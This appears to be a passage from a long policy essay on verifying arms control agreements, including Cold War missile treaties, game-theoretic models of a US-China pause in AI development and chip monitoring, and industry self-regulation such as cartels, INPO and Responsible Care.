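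| Decision | Companies | American military interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1926 | Chemists opposed | Army's gas service opposed | United States stays out until 1975 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Little involved | Programme already abandoned | Ban without inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical makers in favour | Most weapons already due for destruction | Ban with inspections |
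| Biological inspection protocol, 2001 | Drug firms opposed routine visits | Defence research to protect | United States rejects it |

The 1972 case is the most informative because industry had little part in it. Once the United States saw no need for germ weapons, it could accept a ban without a business campaign. Military decisions are not a complete explanation, however, because the United States gave up both germ and chemical weapons before signing the ban on each, yet accepted factory inspections only for chemicals.

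Companies could sometimes act against the military's wishes. In 1990 two American manufacturers refused to sell the Army thionyl chloride, an ingredient for a new generation of nerve gas shells, and production stalled. But Washington was already negotiating deep cuts with Moscow, so the refusal probably only hastened the end of a programme that was losing support.

In 2001 the Pentagon had its own reasons to dislike visits. That September, *The New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects, including one in which the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials considered the projects defensive and legal, but a fuller system of declarations and visits could have forced them to explain the work to rival governments.

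Biology also explains some of the difference. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a small sample and sterilise the equipment afterwards. Inspectors would therefore have learned less about weapons at a biological site than at a chemical one, with a greater risk of exposing confidential information belonging to the company or government that ran it. Industry and the military were both responding to this problem, so their opposition does not count as two independent causes.

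Military considerations probably decided whether the United States would give up each weapon, while industry had more influence over how much inspection the country would accept. Even if the drug companies had supported the 2001 protocol, the government would still have wanted to protect its defence research. If the Pentagon had dropped its objections instead, the protocol would still have needed 67 Senate votes while an important industry lobbied against routine visits.

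## Inspection between rival states

The United States rejected inspections of biological laboratories in 2001 partly because foreign visitors might learn too much. Governments have the same worry about most weapons. An inspector who enters a missile plant to check that it makes no banned missiles can also see how it makes the permitted ones. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control.

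### Too little inspection and too much

Coe and Vaynman find that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully account for why arms control is so rare. A government can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect, so they set out to explain why governments so often refuse.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. In each period, a secret programme has a chance *q* of producing the weapon. If it hasn't succeeded yet, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The agreement is worth V to the state that might arm. It loses V if its rival detects the programme, or once the weapon exists and everybody knows. Having the weapon is worth G more to it than the punishment for a failed attempt, and each attempt costs *k*. Leaving out discounting, the state keeps the limit if

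[*q* + (1 − *q*)τ] × V ≥ *q*G − *k*

Suppose V is 1, G is 6, *k* is 0.05 and *q* is 10 percent. The watching state then needs at least a 50 percent chance of detection in each period. The required chance rises if its rival could build the weapon faster, reaching 82 percent when *q* is 15 percent.

There is also an upper limit. Let τₘᵢₙ be the lowest detection rate that deters cheating and τₘₐₓ the highest that the inspected state can safely allow. Above τₘₐₓ, the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack or out-arm its rival than to keep the agreement. A deal with inspectors is possible only if

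τₘᵢₙ ≤ τₘₐₓ

If spies and satellites already provide τₘᵢₙ, the two states can do without inspectors. These illustrative figures show the three outcomes:

| Detection needed | Detection without inspectors | Highest safe level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | Irrelevant | Agreement without inspectors |
| 50% | 20% | 70% | Agreement with inspectors |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | No agreement |

If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the states in Coe and Vaynman's model could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a cheating state would make no more progress before its rival reacted than it would have made without an agreement. Neither side would risk anything by signing, and both would save the cost of arming. This depends on inspectors detecting a breach almost as soon as it begins. If detection takes longer, the cheating state gains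 a head start, and the condition for delayed retaliation given earlier applies again.

The distance between the two limits depends on the weapon and the country. Plants that make fissile material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without visiting other sites. Turning the material into a bomb takes little space and resembles ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this division, providing for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a gap, but visits to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets, and Iran might have refused any deal that included them.

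### Saddam's palaces and Britain's empty stores

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting his own life. Washington was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also provided his bodyguards. Nearly all the visits Iraq blocked were to sites of this kind, and on captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger to the regime.

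The recordings make this account of Iraq's motives convincing. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without the security problem, full inspections would have prevented the war. That is less certain, because Congress had made Saddam's removal official American policy in 1998, and a clean report might not have satisfied everyone in Washington.

Between the world wars, naval treaties limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. The British Admiralty thought it would soon hear of any new one, and nobody asked for inspectors. The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but a factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. France insisted on inspections, which had worked in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. Britain refused because inspectors would have found its stocks of war material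 dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. US officials similarly worried that Japan would discover how weak American defences in the Philippines were.

Without inspectors, states detected fewer violations than this account suggests. Japan built oversized cruisers, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Coe and Vaynman accept that spies could not catch small excesses in tonnage but think these mattered little, because a large excess would have been noticed. So the naval treaties reliably limited the number of battleships, which were easy to count, but were much less reliable at limiting the size of each ship.

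The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings, including the Cold War, account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This share shows how important the cases are, but it does not measure how much spending better inspection would have prevented.

### Satellites and counting rules

In a 1951 estimate quoted in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. The agency thought the Soviet Union would learn a lot from inspections of atomic research, while the United States would learn more about general conditions in a closed country.

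In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles and bombers, with inspectors to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused. American officials had privately decided that they could not accept the inspections either, because inspectors might learn about warheads and the devices that helped them get past defences. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have allowed at home, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

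Spy satellites let each side see more of the other's territory without permission. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department account, a lot of research went into ways to check compliance with an agreement without entering the other side's territory. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended on 26 May 1972 with the missile defence treaty described earlier and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", chiefly satellites, and not to deliberately hide weapons from them. They also used a joint commission to discuss suspected breaches in private.

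A satellite could photograph a missile silo but not reliably count the missiles a country had made. The negotiators therefore limited silos and submarine launch tubes. The Congressional Research Service (1982) attributed the choice partly to what each side could monitor. But this left both countries free to put more warheads on each missile, and both did.

SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with part of this problem through counting rules. A framework agreed at Vladivostok in 1974 limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could carry several independently aimed warheads. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo had, but the United States and the Soviet Union could observe each other's test flights. So if either side had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, all its launchers of that type counted towards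 the lower limit, whatever was inside them. Similarly, under the treaty text in Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT II*, a plane of a heavy bomber type was exempt from the limit only if visible differences showed that it could not do a heavy bomber's job.

The 1991 START treaty took the method further by assigning each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. For a new type, this was the largest number its owner had tested on it, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*. The treaty also let inspectors look inside the front section of selected missiles to check that they carried no more warheads than their assigned number.

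The US Senate never ratified SALT II. Both governments still observed its main limits until 1986, according to the reference article *SALT Treaties*. Satellite verification didn't depend on ratification, so each side could keep checking the other.

### A sensor at the factory gate

Satellites alone were not enough to monitor the medium-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union were placing in and near Europe in the early 1980s, because the missiles were small and travelled on vehicles that could move at night. When talks began in 1980, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union saw this as a way for the Americans to study all its weapons.

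As an agreement came closer, American officials began to dislike their own proposal, which would have given Soviet inspectors the right to enter plants that worked on stealth aircraft and advanced radar. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections at all. Officials nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

One Soviet plant was especially hard to inspect because it made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles looked much alike and had the same first stage. Inspectors could have identified each missile by opening its canister, but they would also have seen how the SS-25 was made. American engineers developed a type of X-ray scanner for the factory exit that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed. Inspectors could use it to identify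 an SS-20 while learning very little else.

The Soviet position also changed, as officials reviewed their old fears of inspection and decided they had exaggerated them. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that visitors would see the poor state of Soviet divisions. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to suspect that the generals wanted to hide incompetence from their own government as much as secrets from the Americans. By 1987 Moscow was offering inspections inside missile plants, which was more than Washington wanted.

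The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in December 1987, banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors checked the initial declarations, watched the destruction of missiles and made visits at short notice. Each country also kept a permanent team at the gate of one factory in the other. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Soviet officials closely watched the scanner that American inspectors used at the Soviet factory, and once complained that its images were several centimetres too large.

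In the model's terms, the scanner provided the detection the treaty required without pushing openness above the safe limit. But the Soviet rethink also had political causes, which complicate the case. If leaders who want an agreement judge the same inspections to be safer, a security problem may be mild partly because they want a deal.

### Whether governments want to check

Some writers doubt that verification explains as much as Coe and Vaynman suggest. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their shared dominance from challenges that might have led to war between them. On this view, satellites made an agreement possible, but the two governments also needed a reason to want one. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, calls the focus on technical problems of verification appropriate, but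 starts from the question of why adversaries negotiate at all. In reply to one version of this objection, Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, but this holds only if its rival would sign an agreement that left the rival inferior.

Another objection is that governments may not act on the violations they detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The long dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar partly supports this, although Moscow eventually gave way. Proposals to pause AI also face the problem that governments may not act on what they detect.

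### How long could two countries pause AI?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid an AI race, pause development in 2035 at the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) examines whether two rivals could sustain such a pause when either might continue development in secret.

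In Gan's model, a follower is six months behind a leader and advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means absorbing the leader's methods. Diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but closes only about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to absorb and has to rely on its own slower research, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

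Those 12 months are the leader's response window. If the leader discovers a secret programme and restarts within that time, it stays ahead. The window shrinks during a pause because both countries go on installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that, because research has diminishing returns, it takes two doublings of computing power to double the speed of research. A secret programme that starts in month 24 begins from the same level of capability as one that starts on the first day, but its research is four times as fast. It catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12. The time falls by about half, rather than three-quarters, because diffusion doesn't depend on computing power.

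A monitoring system that is adequate at the start of a pause can therefore become inadequate later, even if its performance doesn't change. Detecting a secret programme after ten months would be soon enough at the start. In month 12, a ten-month delay would be too long because the follower would need only 8.61 months to catch up.

Gan then asks whether both countries would agree to pay for the monitoring. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with the leader's listed first:

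| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

These numbers combine the value of survival, the value of strategic control and the cost of development. They include a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

A country that secretly advances during a joint pause gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts. Cheating therefore yields 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, where *p* is the chance of timely detection. Once *p* reaches about 32 percent, this is no better than the 2.5 from pausing. If the rival has less time to detect cheating, monitoring must be more intensive to keep *p* at that level. A joint pause gives each country 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept a monitoring burden greater than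 1.5.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them, even though the visible gap between the two hasn't changed.

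Different assumptions change the date:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes the pause less dangerous, which makes cooperation worth more and cheating relatively less tempting. The game ends at month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause because a secret programme that began later could not catch up before the scheduled restart. Cooperation does not fail at that point.

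A follower catches up sooner when the two countries are more alike. If it is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for in the basic example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between them could at least begin.

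### What Gan's figures depend on

Gan assumed these inputs. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan states that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The months in the tables therefore do not predict how long a treaty would last. More generally, Gan finds that growing computing power shortens the response window in every variation where one exists.

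The payoffs also assume less danger than the scenario from which Gan took the other inputs, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leader discovered a secret programme early in the pause, it would do better to keep waiting than to join such a race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 25 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once.

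In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a greater hazard makes pacing easier to sustain. In Gan's model, it can make restraint harder to sustain, because restraint depends on a threat to race, which becomes more dangerous to carry out as the hazard grows.

With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. That level of monitoring is enough for a government that weighs its gains and losses exactly as the model does, but a more cautious rival might want to cut the chance of success to 10 percent. At the start of the pause, that would take about six times as much monitoring and cost about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 that either country gains.

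Gan also treats being overtaken as a defeat in itself. In the basic example, a leader that ignored a secret programme for the full 36 months would fall behind for a time but still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that final result matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. Gan's assumption makes more sense if, for example, the follower could use a temporary lead to disable the leader's programme.

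Monitoring a real pause would both cost money and reveal secrets. Gan's model includes only the expense, while Coe and Vaynman's includes the loss of secrets but almost no expense. Plan A, for example, would make research transparent, which could help a follower absorb the leader's methods. In the simpler version of Gan's model, where research speed is constant, doubling the rate of diffusion would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8. An inspection system could therefore shorten the response time it was meant to protect.

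### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

Under Plan A, each country would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters. Chips and data centres are the parts of AI development that most resemble missile silos. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare those companies' sales records with the chips they find. A data centre large enough to train a leading model draws as much electricity as a town and needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

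Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. The same machines can train a new model, run an existing one for customers or carry out safety research, which Gan's two countries would continue throughout the pause. These uses look much alike from above. Inspectors would need records from inside the data centre, but the same building may hold customers' data, military work and finished models. Anyone who copied those models would have much of what the developer had spent years building.

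An equivalent of the INF scanner for AI chips would help inspectors confirm that the chips were not training a large model, without revealing the chips' other work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI development that uses thousands of advanced chips. They include security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Several methods are needed because a government might defeat any one of them. Some of the technology does not exist yet, and some still needs testing against determined attempts to fool it.

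Algorithms are much harder to check. A better training method may be a few pages of mathematics, and researchers can develop it without a large data centre. It can let a smaller cluster do what once required a larger one, so a fixed limit on computing power permits more capable models over time. Developers can also divide some work among many sites that are each too small to be inspected. Lowering the size threshold would catch more of these sites, but it would also bring in universities and ordinary businesses, and with them many more secrets to protect.

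In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, proposed a treaty that would limit the computation used in training and ban some kinds of research by law. The training limit would be verified by tracking chips and their use. They think the plan would work with current technology, but accept that new ways of developing AI could weaken it. The research ban would be harder to verify because ideas leave so little physical trace. For many years, the Soviet Union concealed a biological programme with tens of thousands of workers, which left much more physical evidence than an idea does.

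States have had some success limiting the visible part of a technology while the rest continued to advance. SALT I, for example, limited missile silos and launch tubes. A limit on large AI training runs could similarly slow the most expensive route to more capable systems. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly developers found cheaper routes, and inspectors could not measure that pace directly.

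### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit its development. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what it calls "super intelligence", with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

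A hotline between rival states could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It needs little verification because neither country gives anything up, but that also means it places almost no limits on what they do. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nearly nine years before they first agreed to limit their missiles.

Trump and Xi met again in China in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the affirmation in its written account.

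An unwritten understanding is open to many interpretations. A commander who has only seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is still formally involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to act faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. An inspector would also struggle to check how much commanders rely on it, since that may depend on software settings or on how officers behave during a war.

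Trump has cited economic potential and national leadership as his reasons for refusing an AI slowdown. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and will not permit rules that destroy its potential. He called the technology "almost completely good", but added that it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". He has also said that beating China matters most in the AI race.

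China's published policy gives different grounds for resisting limits. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold others back. The initiative supports international safety rules but doesn't discuss a joint pause, so it is only indirect evidence of how Beijing would respond to one. Still, a pause that preserved an American lead would be hard to reconcile with the initiative, much as the Baruch Plan was unacceptable to Moscow.

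American restrictions on chip sales make this harder. They could lengthen the response window by slowing Chinese research. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity increases its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. But the restrictions give China reason to see any American proposal for a pause as another attempt to keep it behind. The United States still licenses some sales, including those of Nvidia's H200 processors.

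Neither government's reasons for opposing a limit have much to do with inspection. Better monitoring devices would make a limit easier to keep, but a president who thinks a slowdown would waste the technology's potential would still object, and so would a rival who thinks it would leave him permanently second.

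## Self-regulation by firms and scientists

Firms and scientists sometimes limit themselves without waiting for governments to agree. In self-regulation, an industry or profession writes rules and enforces them on its own members. Enforcement can be weak because colleagues and competitors may prefer to ignore violations.

Among agreements between competing firms, economists know most about cartels, which are agreements to raise prices or restrict output. Cartels are illegal in most rich countries today, but they offer the closest thing to a base rate for how long rival firms can cooperate.

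### How long cartels last

Suppose *n* equal firms share a monopoly profit of Π in each period, so that each earns Π/*n*. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all of Π for one period, and open competition then leaves everyone with nothing. With these payoffs, the condition for restraint in repeated games becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two firms can sustain a cartel if their discount factor is at least 0.5, while five firms need 0.8 and twenty need 0.95. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts would undermine most cartels.

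Many cartels have lasted longer than his argument suggests. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed samples of cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s and found average lifetimes of 3.7 to 10 years. About half the cartels broke up within five years, but between 12 and 37 percent lasted more than ten, depending on the sample. An attempt to fix the price of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, collapsed within a year because one major producer refused to cooperate, while the De Beers diamond cartel went a hundred years before its first breakdown.

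Levenstein and Suslow also looked at nineteen industries that researchers had studied in detail, with fifty separate cartels among them:

| Main cause of breakdown | Share of cartels |
|---|---|
| New firms entering the market | Just over a third |
| Failure to agree on new terms | About a quarter |
| World wars | 15% |
| Legal action | A little over 10% |
| Cheating | Less than 10% |

Studies of larger samples attribute 24 to 59 percent of cartel breakdowns to internal conflict, but they count secret cheating and open disagreement together. The case studies suggest that disagreement causes more of these breakdowns than cheating does. When demand falls or one member's costs change, the old quotas no longer suit everyone, and the firms have to bargain again.

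Cheating ended few of these cartels, partly because members worked hard to make it visible. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, companies exchanged monthly sales figures. A company that sold more than its quota one year had to buy citric acid from an under-quota member the next, which corrected the imbalance without a price war. Levenstein (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may be a result of instability as well as a cause. The finding still fits the theory of repeated games, in which players never have to carry out a threat that works.

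New competitors are harder to manage, because the high prices that benefit a cartel's members also attract outsiders. In one sample of export cartels, a cartel in its tenth year was 28 to 48 percent more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. But experience helps. Swedish brewers repeatedly failed to limit competition before they formed a fairly successful cartel in 1894 and another in 1906 that lasted fifty years.

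These figures are only a rough guide to other agreements among competitors. Prosecutors chose many of the cases, so nobody knows how long undetected cartels last. Some cartels also survived formally but had little effect on prices, the same problem of depth that affects treaties. A cartel makes money for its members as long as they all comply, whereas a safety rule usually costs firms money. But firms with a safety agreement can publish their rules and invite inspectors, which a secret cartel can't do.

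### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and confused operators caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island's operators. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own safety standards. In December 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined.

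About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch control room and maintenance work and interview employees. They compare what they see with the industry's best practice, which is usually more demanding than the law. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and the company must explain how it will correct the problems.

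INPO shares the grades with the other companies but not with the public. At its annual conference, the chief executives met without their staff and saw every company's grade by name. An executive with a poor grade had to face people whose own plants might close if his had an accident. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in the early 1990s, described this mutual dependence in his book *Hostages of Each Other*.

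Poor grades cost the electricity companies money through insurance. The companies own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its customers to belong to INPO and uses the grades in setting premiums. Federal law also makes the companies share the cost of a major accident. From 1988, each reactor's owner could owe up to $63 million for damage caused by another owner's reactor.

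The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order a plant to shut down. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years. Early in 1988 INPO told the plant owner's directors that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the two most senior executives soon left. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) borrows Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It notes that INPO has twice chosen to give the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case.

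American plants improved greatly during INPO's first two decades:

| Indicator | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns in about a year of operation, typical reactor | About 7 | Below 1 |
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 56% | 88% |
| Combined radiation dose of workers, per reactor | About 790 person-rem | About 120 person-rem |

It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Every company joined INPO at the start, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this problem affects most self-regulation in industries with few firms.

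INPO has also missed serious problems. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor federal inspectors had caught the damage in time.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful firm suffered from its competitors' mistakes. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which was then helping to design chemical weapons inspections, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

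Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than a hundred recommended practices. The codes prescribed actions but did not set the results companies had to achieve. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could do so by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

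Some scholars expected the programme to work anyway. Executives might be ashamed to report slow progress to their peers, staff might adopt new values, and companies could learn cheaper ways to reduce waste. Sceptics expected careless companies to join to improve their reputation and change little. Membership could even protect them, because a company accused of negligence could say it had followed accepted industry practice.

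King and Lenox tested these predictions with data on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. American plants had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and type of production. A company's score was the average for its plants.

The companies that joined were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more than expected. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. Their scores fell behind by about 0.045 standard deviations a year, which would add up to about a quarter of a standard deviation over six years. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with less than 2 points for members.

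The firms that joined Responsible Care may have faced harder problems from the beginning, so this doesn't prove that the program slowed them down. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, the effect was no longer statistically significant. But that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add that the data on changes in production were poor. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report the ratio of its output to the previous year's as 0.8, 8 or 80.

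Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of Responsible Care from the kind of company that joined it. If local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, Dow would have less to lose by joining the programme. If it then joined, its plant in Louisiana would become a member too, for reasons unrelated to conditions there. The researchers used this kind of variation in membership to estimate the programme's effect on 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. On average, members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee any more than similar plants outside the programme. By several estimates, their toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher, which would cancel more than a year of the industry's usual progress. The final analysis, published in 2013 with a larger sample of 3,278 plants, found that the programme raised toxicity-weighted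 pollution by 15.9 percent.

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. To isolate the effect of membership, it used pollution rules that made companies more likely to join but should not have affected accidents directly. By this estimate, membership reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. A simpler comparison of similar plants found a reduction of only 0.66 per 100. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but even the smaller reduction would have saved the industry about $180 million a year.

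A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion harms the company itself, destroying its equipment, injuring its workers and putting its name in the news. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, who may never know which factory made them ill. Advice from other firms was enough to help companies do what already benefited them, but not to make them spend money on other people's health.

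Responsible Care may also have protected the industry's reputation. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in 2008 that accidents at one chemical company had lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the programme began. King and Lenox had warned of this possibility. Unlike a fishing association, which can protect its members only by keeping fish in the sea, a trade association can protect its members by improving what the public thinks of them.

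### What set INPO apart

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US nuclear operator | About 180 chemical companies, many others outside |
| Who checked | Visiting teams | Each company itself |
| Cost of a poor result | Peer pressure, higher premiums | Offers of help |
| Outside authority | NRC could shut a plant | No agency enforced the codes |
| Members' markets | Mostly regional monopolies | Competition for customers |

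The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. One that is easy to overlook is competition. In the 1980s, most American electricity companies sold power in their own territory at prices approved by state officials. They could usually recover the cost of safety work from customers, and they lost no sales by helping another company run its reactor. A chemical company that spent more on pollution control could lose customers to one that spent less, and sharing a better production method might help a rival undercut it.

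From the late 1990s, about half of America's reactors passed from regulated companies to owners that sold their power on open markets. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety had improved at these plants after the sales, so nuclear self-regulation did not depend on regional monopolies. This was only a partial test, because the new owners still had the same inspectors, insurer and regulator, and an unplanned shutdown now cost them the market price of the lost power. Safety and profit were therefore more closely linked than they were for a chemical company with toxic waste.

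The evidence on chemical accidents also suggests that self-regulation doesn't always need penalties. Outside checks matter most where a company gains by doing less than it promised. Andrew King takes a similar view in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he lists what successful programmes share: pressure from governments or campaign groups, impartial checks, and a way to revise the rules.

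The chemical industry eventually required outside checks on participants in its programme. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and required outside verification of plant security, according to a programme official cited in the student newspaper article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. In 2005 it made independent certification compulsory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Competition law had been one obstacle to stronger measures, because it limits how far competitors may penalise one another.

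### A pause among scientists

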